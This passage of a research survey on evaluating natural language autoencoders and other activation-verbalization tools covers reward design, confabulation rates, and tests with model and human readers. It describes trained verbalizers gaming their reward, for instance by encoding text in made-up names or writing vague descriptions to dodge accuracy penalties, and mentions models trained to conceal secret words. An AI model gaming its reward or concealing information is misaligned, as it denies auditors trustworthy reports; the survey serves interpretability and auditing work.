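R also doesn't cover every kind of claim. Lek and colleagues excluded predictions about the coming text and claims about the model's hidden computation, because they can't be checked against the source. For example, the judge would skip a claim that the model read the customer's date as 5 March, but would check the claim about the kettle.

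### Gains that stop or reverse

Bazzani and Mossing tracked a wider range of outcomes, most of them closer to what an auditor wants to know. They trained four versions of an NLA for Qwen3-8B that differed in which activations the verbalizer received. They trained each version three times, for 500 iterations of reinforcement learning.

Three of their evaluations concern facts about an author that a model may detect but be unable to report reliably. A judge reads several descriptions of activations from one document and estimates the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written (between 1700 and 1920), or the native language of someone writing an English essay.

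Another evaluation comes close to the shop case because it is about why the model made a mistake. Qwen answers 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the misleading square and ask again. The square caused the mistake if Qwen now answers correctly, but not if it gives the same wrong answer. The judge has to use a description of the activation at the last square to tell whether the square caused the mistake. Anthropic's version tested for a fact about the text (whether the squares mark right answers), while this one tests for what the model would have done with a different text.

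In the MATH evaluation, Qwen has to answer a math problem without writing out any reasoning, and the judge checks whether the description names a plausible solution method. The remaining evaluations include recovering a secret word that a model was trained to conceal, and naming a concept that the researchers added to the model's activations by steering.

Every evaluation improved dramatically in the first 100 iterations. After that they diverged:

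| Evaluation | After iteration 100 |
|---|---|
| Secret word, steered concept | Keep improving for most of training |
| Influence of a misleading hint, age of a blog's author | Little further change |
| MATH method, historical period of a book | Decline |

The reconstruction reward kept rising throughout the run, so an engineer who chose the checkpoint with the highest FVE would have picked one that was worse at naming the method and the period than a much earlier checkpoint.

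Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why the descriptions may lack useful information. One is that the activations may not contain it. This could explain the flat curve for hints, since a single activation may carry little information about what the model would have done without the square. A blogger's age may be hard to infer, and even Claude Opus 4.8 is much worse at inferring it from the text than at inferring a book's period or a writer's native language.

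Missing information can't explain a decline, however. The target model stays fixed, so information conveyed at iteration 100 is still available at iteration 500. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that in this case the activations contain the information, but training doesn't reward stating it enough. Their descriptions can't exceed 150 tokens, so each phrase leaves less room for others. Suppose that stating a book's period reduces the reconstruction error slightly, and that quoting the last few words of the text in the same space reduces it more. Reinforcement learning will gradually replace the period with the quotation. In the shop case, it could replace "the model treats the purchase date as 5 March" with "ends with a request for money back", which the engineer can already see.

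The third explanation is that training does reward reporting the information, but the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to do it. This fits the secret words and steered concepts, and further training with the same objective might help in those cases.

The explanation for the declines is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, for instance by relaxing the length limit and checking whether the period returns. The MATH score is also a loose measure because the judge is given the problem and Qwen's answer and accepts any plausible method. Part of the early gain could therefore come from descriptions that name a standard technique, whether or not Qwen used it. All 12 runs used the same 8-billion-parameter model.

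A reversal also appeared when Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained NLAs on the differences between an original model's activations and those of versions trained to conceal a word. For Gemma-3-12B, recovery of the word peaked between the first and second passes through the data and then declined. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the improvement came in the first pass and lasted. The best time to stop training seems to depend on the target model as well as on what one wants to know.

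### Information that a single guess can't reward

Giving the verbalizer more space wouldn't help with information that has no effect on the reconstruction score. Lek and colleagues' formula for the lowest achievable error shows which information that is.

Let H be an activation of length 1 that fits a description z, and let u be the reconstructor's output, also of length 1. The description usually fits many activations, so the reconstructor has to choose the u that does best on average. Expanding the squared distance gives

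E[‖H − u‖² | z] = E[‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2 u·H | z] = 2 − 2 u·μ

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit z. The product u·μ is largest when u points in the same direction as μ, and it then equals the length of μ. The lowest possible error is therefore

2 − 2‖μ‖

Nothing else about the distribution affects this formula. The activations that fit the description can form one cluster or two clusters far apart, and the result is the same as long as their average is the same.

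The description "horizontal" does not improve reconstruction when an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, because the average activation is zero with or without the description.

Something similar could happen with the customer's date. Suppose the activation moves one way when the model reads 3/5 as 5 March, equally far the other way when it reads it as 3 May, and stays in the middle when it hasn't settled on either. If both readings are equally likely, the description "the model has settled on one reading of the date" rules out the middle position without changing the average, so it would earn no reward. But the engineer would learn that the model has settled on a reading, and could then test the two possibilities.

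Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor an easier task in which such information helps. The reconstructor gets the description together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to work out what the noise was:

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set the mixture. In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after dividing by a, is (0.55, 0.5), with a noise standard deviation of 0.6. Without a description, "right" has a probability of about 51% and "up" about 44%, so the best estimate is (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out "up". "Right" is about 21 times as likely as "left", so the best estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the squared error falls to 0.008.

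The amount of noise matters. With almost none, the copy reveals the activation and the description adds nothing. With almost nothing but noise, the reconstructor is back to guessing the average. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²)

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ runs from −8, almost pure noise, to 8, almost no noise. About 96% of the variation between descriptions came from λ between −4 and 4. Apart from a term that is the same for every description of an activation, R is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the real activation, given the description. In the example, the word "horizontal" raises the reward by about log 2, or 0.69, on average, because it narrows four equally likely options to two.

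### Results with Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues trained Flow-NLAs for the same three models as their ordinary NLAs. They also scored NLAs that Anthropic released for two of these models. In the table, usefulness is the simple average of scores on three tasks, which are classifying the source text, choosing its true continuation from ten candidates, and predicting whether the target model will answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification.

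| Target model | NLA | Usefulness | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released by Anthropic | 86.7 | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| | Ordinary, retrained | 84.1 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.3 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released by Anthropic | 88.2 | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| | Ordinary, retrained | 87.6 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 88.3 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
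| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary, retrained | 82.4 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 81.1 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA was about as useful as the retrained ordinary NLA, and its share of bad claims was 8.5 to 17 percentage points lower. During training, that share stayed near or below its level after the warm start. Flow-NLA's writing still got worse, but only by 0.23 to 0.32 defects per description. So the rise in confabulation that came with the ordinary NLAs' gains in usefulness was avoidable.

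But the four-direction argument doesn't explain this result. It shows that Flow-NLA can reward more kinds of information, but not that it favors true claims over false ones. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favor unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also differs from the ordinary method in ways besides the reward. Its reconstructor has a different warm start, and a running average of recent reconstructors scores the descriptions, which makes the reward steadier. Nobody has tested whether an ordinary NLA would also confabulate less with steadier scoring.

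Even the best Flow-NLA made unsupported or contradicted claims 61% of the time. All three judges were the same language model, and no human read the descriptions for the comparison.

### Rewarding true claims

A more direct approach is to pay the verbalizer for accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing took three NLAs that had finished their 500 iterations and trained them for 50 more with an extra term in the reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and four sampled continuations and gave it a score s from 1 to 9. The reward became

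−(reconstruction error) + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

Bazzani and Mossing chose the coefficient so that accuracy would account for about half of the variation in the reward. The claims became substantially more accurate. The NLAs got worse at naming steered concepts but showed no meaningful loss on the other evaluations.

They had first tried penalizing false claims throughout training, and the descriptions became vague. One source text announces an event meant to raise awareness of a university's Korean language program. The ordinary NLA's description placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, neither of which the text mentions. The NLA trained with supervision throughout called it an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is safer but tells the reader little. The judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague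 statements but penalized errors heavily, so leaving out doubtful details was still a good strategy.

This weakens any measure based on the share of false claims, including the one in the Flow-NLA comparison, because a verbalizer can lower that share by writing "a customer is contacting a shop" every time. Lek and colleagues' usefulness scores make such an extreme strategy unlikely for Flow-NLA, since that description wouldn't reveal the true continuation or the model's response. Truth and usefulness therefore have to be measured together.

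*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a simpler check to the reward in an experiment with Qwen3.6-27B. A program finds every name and number in a description and calculates the share that also occur in the source text. Ordinary training had already raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but ten language-model judges preferred the later descriptions only 54.5% of the time (95% interval 45.2% to 63.5%), which is compatible with no preference. After 800 more steps with the check in the reward, the share of names and numbers found in the source text rose from 12% to 42%. The FVE barely moved, from 0.413 to 0.419, but the same judges preferred the descriptions trained with the check 83.6% of the time.

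The reconstructor used the names. In descriptions from the NLA before the new term was added, swapping all the names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219. Rewriting the topics and styles but keeping the names lowered it by 0.072. Dingeto found that altering a single specific claim rarely mattered, but this experiment altered all of them at once. It seems that the reconstructor could use wrong names as a code for the text, and that training could replace many of them with the right names without making reconstruction worse.

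The check rewards exact matches with the source, so a verbalizer can satisfy it by copying names or by leaving out those it is unsure of. Copied names would make the descriptions more trustworthy, which may be why the judges liked the descriptions. But the engineer wouldn't learn anything about the refusal from these names, since "kettle" and "3/5" are already in the customer's message.

### Comparing finished NLAs

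Of the three Claude NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the target models differ and each NLA had its own training budget and settings. A more capable model might well have activations that are harder to reconstruct and also be better at describing them. Even so, ranking these three NLAs by FVE would have poorly predicted how they did on the evaluations.

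Comparisons on a single target model are more informative. Zhang and Turner's two NLAs had nearly equal FVEs despite the tenfold difference in plausibility. In the Qwen3.6-27B experiment, the share of correct names more than tripled at almost the same FVE. Lek and colleagues' retrained NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had about the same FVE as the released one, around 0.75, but its share of bad claims was 9 points lower. Neither of these two was clearly better overall, though, because the released NLA was better at predicting how the target model would respond to users (82.7 against 74.9).

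Small changes to training can also help one outcome and hurt another. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs without the logarithm in the reward, the NLAs wrote better at the same FVE but scored slightly lower on metrics related to chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.

FVE is still useful for spotting an NLA that has barely learned anything, because nearly every measure of usefulness rose with FVE early in training. It is much less useful for choosing between two NLAs that both reconstruct well. To choose between them, the engineer could collect a few dozen refusals whose cause is already known and count how often each NLA's descriptions mention that cause. The same test would help to choose a checkpoint, because the last one reconstructs best but its descriptions may no longer mention the dates.

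## Testing explanations with a language model as the reader

Collecting refusals with known causes takes work because someone has to diagnose each one first. It is easier to test whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do, because each prediction can be checked against the model's behavior. If the reader is a language model instead of a person, researchers can run the test thousands of times.

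The model reader answers the same questions with the explanation and without it, and its uplift is the difference in accuracy.

The questions usually concern variations on an input. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines counterfactual simulatability as how well an explanation lets users infer the model's output on such variations. In the shop case, the reader might have to predict whether the model would still refuse the refund if the customer had written "3 May" instead of "3/5". The engineer can find the right answer by making the change and running the model again.

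### Why the baseline decides the result

Suppose a reader answers 100 yes-or-no questions of this kind. It gets 50 right with the questions alone, 80 with a description of the activation, 82 with the customer's message, and 83 with both the description and the message. The description's uplift is 30 points over the questions alone but only one point over the message. The one-point uplift matters because the engineer always has the message. A description that merely restated the message could still produce most of the 30-point uplift.

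Lek and colleagues' usefulness judge uses only the description, so its scores measure how much information a description contains, but not how much it adds to what is already in the text.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared two methods older than NLAs with this baseline. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a language model that is processing a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the model completes the sentence. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions using a layer's activations at every token. Earlier work had tested both on simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues added a reader that got the original text and the question but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

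| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

LIT beat the text on some kinds of fact. With Llama, it named the athlete's sport 84% of the time, compared with 76% from the text. But neither method had a higher average than the text alone. This is more a problem with the test than with the methods, because any capable model that sees "United States" can name the dollar, so a correct answer doesn't show what the target model's activations contained.

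### Recovering the text from the activations

Li and colleagues also tested for the problem Chalnev raises, that a verbalizer can recover the text from the activations and then work out the answer itself. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn Llama's activations back into the text that produced them. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the recovered text.

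With activations from every token, this two-step procedure averaged 64%, the same as LIT. With a single activation, the recovered text was much less accurate, and the procedure matched Patchscopes on only about half of the tasks. Patchscopes had an advantage in that comparison because it produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of them contained the answer. Recovering the text is therefore enough to do well on this test, but LIT may work differently.

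To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people. They then asked about each person's country and tastes, using a verbalizer that had not been trained on the biographies. When these facts matched what the person's name suggested, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, the figure fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up answers, both methods scored zero on every question.

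The reverse experiment is more worrying. When only the verbalizer, and not the target model, had learned the biographies, LIT still named the right favorite food 45% of the time. Some of these answers were right by chance, because there were few possible foods, but the verbalizer was evidently supplying facts from its own training.

The zero scores are harder to interpret because the activations may have contained little information for a verbalizer to recover. In a related experiment, probes trained directly on the activations recovered the facts only 18% to 38% of the time, even though each question had at most ten possible answers.

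An NLA's verbalizer starts with the same knowledge as its target model, but their knowledge can differ if an auditor reuses the NLA on a retrained version of the model. If the shop's supplier had retrained the model to read 3/5 as 3 May, the old verbalizer might still report 5 March.

The same problem affects activation oracles, models trained to answer any question about an activation. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) write that oracles are hard to evaluate because they might recover the text, and that current ones also hallucinate and give vague answers.

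### Readers that solve the task themselves

A model reader can also do well without simulating the target model. If the target is usually right, a reader that works out the correct answer will usually predict the target's answer.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of programs that sort texts into categories. The researchers chose the texts so that the program was wrong on half of them, which means a model that always gave the correct category would score 50%. On several datasets, models that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70%. These models must have made at least 40% of the program's mistakes too, presumably because the same texts confuse both.

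Explanations changed these scores only a little. One program classified biographies as those of dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method explained the category "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor". The readers scored 71.2% on average with either method's explanations.

An obvious remedy is to hide the category names, so that the reader has to learn what "Class_0" means from the explanations. Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations for revealing the hidden names. They made up an explanation that gives only the name of the category, such as "surgeon" for Class_0, and it beat every real method even though it contains nothing about how the program decides.

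The readers in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger readers might make better use of explanations. Explanations helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the target's errors in the test. For the shop, that means testing mostly on wrongful refusals, since a reader who knows the 30-day rule can predict the correct decisions without an explanation.

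### Descriptions that beat the text

There is one published case in which a reader did better with NLA descriptions than with the text. Bazzani and Mossing were checking that Qwen3-8B can't reliably report an author's age group, historical period or native language, which are the facts their tests ask about. They asked Qwen for each fact, giving it either the document or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the document. They had removed documents that gave the answer away, and they worded each question in 32 ways. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

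So the descriptions were more than a poor copy of the text, at least for this reader. Qwen's activations apparently reflect who wrote a text, which helps to predict the next word. The NLA put these guesses about the author into words, which Qwen was never trained to do as an assistant.

The result doesn't hold for a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone than Qwen was with either source, so an auditor with access to Opus could give it the document and skip the NLA. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that the test suits models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability, and that testing a stronger model requires questions about something the model can't report itself. They didn't measure whether Opus would do better with both the documents and the descriptions than with the documents alone, which would show whether the descriptions help a strong reader.

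### CHIVE

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for another kind of question. They tested whether tools that read activations help a strong model predict how changing a prompt will change the target model's behavior. Their question-generating system, CHIVE, finds odd behavior in ordinary use, so the researchers don't have to plant any.

CHIVE gives the target model prompts taken mostly from real conversations with chatbots and collects 30 responses to each. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior and tries to find its cause by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses. It typically tries 10 to 15 edits. Another model counts how often the behavior occurs after each edit.

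In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model, even though it traced each step of the arithmetic correctly.

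The system turns such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The system discards everything in between, so that random variation among 30 responses rarely produces a wrong label. The edits to the randomNum prompt show how the rule works:

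| Edit | Responses with the mistake | Change | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 points | True |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 points | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 73% | 13 points | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | 7 points | False |

The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator thought each one worth testing. Language models then filter out claims whose cause is vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur when another model made the edit. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 passed the filters.

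### No uplift from three tools

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, gets the conversation and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition, it gets nothing else. In each of the other conditions, it can use one tool up to five times. It can question an activation oracle, or it can choose up to 32 tokens at a time and get either NLA descriptions or the labels of the 15 most active sparse autoencoder features at each token.

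Karvonen and colleagues score the predictor by the chance that it gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5. They repeated the test for Gemma with two other companies' models as predictors:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
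| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and the sparse autoencoder made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target model, and with the vaguer claims left in. Allowing Opus between two and ten tool calls, or between 16 and 64 tokens per call, changed the score by at most 0.012, and every confidence interval included zero. On short conversations, the researchers gave Opus the description of every token, in case it was choosing the wrong ones, but this didn't help. An overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to find better prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either.

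When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, the tools gave no uplift even on the claims about which the predictor had been unsure, which is evidence against the idea that the baseline left no room for improvement. After training on about 37,000 claims about itself, Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 on the vaguer claims, compared with 0.822 for Opus, which suggests that Opus could have done better on them. A different model trained on the same kind of data about Qwen did as well as Qwen, so the advantage seems to come from experience with Qwen's behavior and not from access to its internal state.

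### Why the descriptions didn't help

The tools affected the predictor's answers. With the NLA, it changed its answer on 16% of the true claims, in which the edit mattered, and on 10% of the false ones, in which it didn't. More than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect", so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones.

Some changes in the predictor's estimates were improvements. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt required the chatbot to reply in natural language. None of the descriptions distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor reasoned that this requirement would make no difference and lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. The claim was false.

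In another case, a user asked what goals streamers on the site Twitch set for their channels, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor attributed the choice to fame and wrongly lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32.

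The descriptions usually mention both the part of the prompt that matters and the behavior it causes, but almost never connect the two. Karvonen and colleagues had a model search the descriptions for explicit statements that this part of the prompt caused the behavior. The model found such statements for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token in the conversation, instead of only the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

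Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The predictor could get nearly all of the information in them from the conversation, and adding them to its estimates improved the score by 0.001. For the engineer at the shop, the missing statement would be that the model refuses because of how it reads the date.

It isn't clear whether better tools could supply such statements. The activations may contain the causal link even though the tools don't find it. The link may also lie in the model's weights, which determine how one activation leads to the next. In that case, no description of a single activation would reveal it.

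### What CHIVE leaves open

Anyone who can run the target model can test an edit directly, so predicting the result isn't useful in itself. CHIVE is a proxy for cases that can't be checked this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues treat the null result as a bad sign for those cases. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because every cause in CHIVE is visible in the prompt. The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, partly because a planted behavior can show up in the activations as something the prompt never mentions.

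The test also excludes steering and other interventions, since they would come close to running the experiment. The couplet experiment with "rabbit" and "mouse" would not count in an NLA's favor in this test because its evidence came from an intervention.

A defender of NLAs could add that the predictor only has to judge a possible cause that the claim already names, while an NLA may be more useful for suggesting causes nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four puzzles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, including the English prompts that got Russian replies. They described each behavior without its cause and asked two older Claude models, trained before the NLA work appeared, for five hypotheses. The published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts at every puzzle. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 put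 the faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10.

The researchers wrote these descriptions knowing the answers, so their wording may have helped. Even when a list of three hypotheses includes the right one, someone still has to rule out the other two. But the experiment weakens the claim that the NLA found causes that would have been hard to think of without it.

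### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Uplift depends on the reader, even among language models. Karvonen and colleagues also trained target models to explain their own behavior and gave the explanations to five readers of different ability. The explanations helped the weakest readers, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, which made the strongest readers' predictions worse. The strong readers already predicted well from the conversation, so wrong explanations could reduce their accuracy more. A null result with Opus therefore doesn't rule out that the descriptions would help an engineer who has little time to read a long conversation.

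*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models and people more directly. Both predicted a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without the model's written explanation of its answer to a related question. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model reader and 15 for a stronger one. The 28 human participants saw only GPT-4's explanations, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions in each condition, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The models' gains may be inflated, because the models, unlike the people, could decline to guess. But on the questions that people answered, the model reader agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

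A less demanding requirement is that models and people agree on which explanations are best. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, with a method they call SimEvals. Their readers were small neural networks, not language models, and they trained a separate one for each kind of explanation. Most of the explanations were importance scores, which rate how much each input contributed to a prediction. LIME, SHAP and GAM compute these scores in different ways. Anchors instead gives conditions on the inputs, such as an age range.

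The study covered three tasks for the reader: predicting a model's output, predicting whether that output would rise if one input increased, and detecting a fault in the training data, where the average age has replaced some people's real ages. The human results for the first task come from an earlier study. For each of the other two, the researchers recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions and then 15 test questions.

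| Task | Explanation | Trained network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
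| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The large differences between explanations held for both networks and people. LIME was clearly best for predicting the effect of a change, and SHAP and GAM were clearly best for finding the fault. Smaller differences did not carry over from networks to people. SHAP raised the network's accuracy slightly on the second task, but people who had SHAP did slightly worse than people with no explanation, though the statistical evidence for both differences is weak.

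The networks were 12 to 36 points more accurate than people, and their uplift did not reliably predict people's uplift. LIME added about 11 points for both on the first task, but 39 points for the network and 21 for people on the second. More practice doesn't explain the gap, because the network already scored 94.5% with LIME after 16 examples. Some people learned to use the scores well, while others never learned to.

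Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. It would be sensible to use model readers this way for NLAs too, as long as the differences are large. It is uncertain whether the same agreement holds for free text, because importance scores are short and the study kept them simple. In pilot runs, people struggled once the data had three or more inputs. The predictor in CHIVE could request 160 NLA descriptions for a single claim, and an engineer reading that many might well miss the one that mentioned the date.

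## Testing explanations with people who must predict the model

Language models can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but only tests on people can show how much an engineer gains from them. Researchers can give people the same task they give the language models, which is to predict what the explained model will do. Someone who has learned from an explanation how that model works should be better at this.

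### Running the test

Suppose the shop wants to know whether NLA descriptions help its engineers understand the refund model. It randomly splits the engineers into two groups. Both groups study the same 16 customer messages and the model's decisions, and one group also gets a description of the activation at the end of each message. Everyone then reads 20 new messages, without decisions or descriptions, and predicts whether the model will grant each refund. The uplift is the difference in accuracy between the groups. *ConSim* (2025) uses the same study and prediction phases, after an initial phase that introduces the task. Its protocol works for both human and model readers.

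In another version, the engineers see the kettle complaint, the refusal and the description, and predict how a change, such as replacing "3/5" with "3 May", would affect the decision. About half of the changes should alter the decision, because otherwise people could score well by always making the same prediction.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how long the descriptions take to read or whether they make engineers overconfident. An NLA description of 500 tokens is roughly 375 words and takes about a minute and a half to read, so 16 of them take about 24 minutes. If the engineers with descriptions do better, it may be only because they spent longer thinking about the messages. The shop should therefore record the time or give both groups the same amount. It should also ask the engineers how likely each prediction is to be right. Engineers who are 85% sure on average but right 65% of the time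 are overconfident, and a description that widens this gap may do harm even if accuracy rises slightly.

### Readers, leaks and control groups

Test participants should resemble the people who will use the explanations. Online workers are cheap to hire and can judge pictures of animals, but they may not know what an activation is. The most useful explanation for a novice may also differ from the most useful one for an expert.

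The explanation must not reveal the answer. The invented description of the kettle complaint ends with "A polite refusal comes next," so an engineer who has it while predicting the decision can copy the answer without understanding anything about dates. This is why engineers in the first version of the test have no descriptions of the new messages.

Not all studies take this precaution. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted how a program would classify a text while looking at the explanation for that text, which included how much each concept contributed to each class. The researchers also chose texts that the programs classified with 80–90% accuracy, so participants, like some model readers, could do well by ignoring the explanation and classifying the texts correctly.

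The control group needs the same messages and decisions as the group that gets explanations, since people learn from examples even without explanations. A second control group could get descriptions of unrelated activations, to test whether any extra text helps by making people pay more attention. For NLAs, a third group should get an ordinary summary of each message, written without access to the activations. If the summaries help as much as the descriptions, the benefit comes from having a summary, not from information about the model's internals.

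The same test could directly measure whether better reconstruction helps people. One group would read descriptions from an NLA checkpoint with an FVE of 0.4, and another would read descriptions of the same activations from a checkpoint with an FVE of 0.7. Researchers could repeat the comparison across several NLAs and checkpoints to see whether people predict the model more accurately as FVE rises.

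### How many judgments

Small studies of this kind can easily miss a real benefit. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies without and with explanations, and p̄ their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments. For 60% and 70%, the two terms in the brackets are 1.32 and 0.56. Their sum squared is about 3.56, and dividing by 0.1² gives 356.

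| Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Independent judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 82 |
| 60% | 70% | 356 |
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% | 62% | about 9,340 |

Twenty judgments by one engineer are not independent, because some engineers are better at the task than others. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between answers from the same person is ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The shop would then need about 695 judgments, or 35 engineers, in each group. It would also need many different messages, since testing a hundred engineers on the same five messages would reveal little about other messages.

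Testing the same people before and after they see explanations takes fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. But people may also improve with practice, so some of them should repeat the test without seeing explanations.

### Ratings are a poor substitute

Asking engineers whether a description helped would be much easier than testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared people's ratings of explanations with their predictions of a model's output. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and gathered 2,166 predictions about two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

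The students first predicted the networks' outputs without explanations, then predicted them again after receiving explanations. The tests covered new inputs and altered versions of inputs whose outputs the students had been told. Hase and Bansal balanced the networks' right and wrong answers and required a prediction for every input, so that an explanation couldn't look good by applying to only a few easy cases.

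Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor, a prototype method that shows a similar known example, a method that shows the edits that would flip the network's decision, and a composite of all four. Only two results were statistically clear. LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model on the personal records by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 20), and prototypes raised it on altered inputs by 9.5 points (1 to 18). Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one result this strong. Most of the other intervals were wide enough to include a useful benefit.

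The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system reached its answer. The composite was among the highest rated, but on the personal records it improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. LIME had the highest rating on those records and did improve accuracy. Across individual questions about altered film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This interval provides no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but it does not rule out a modest relationship.

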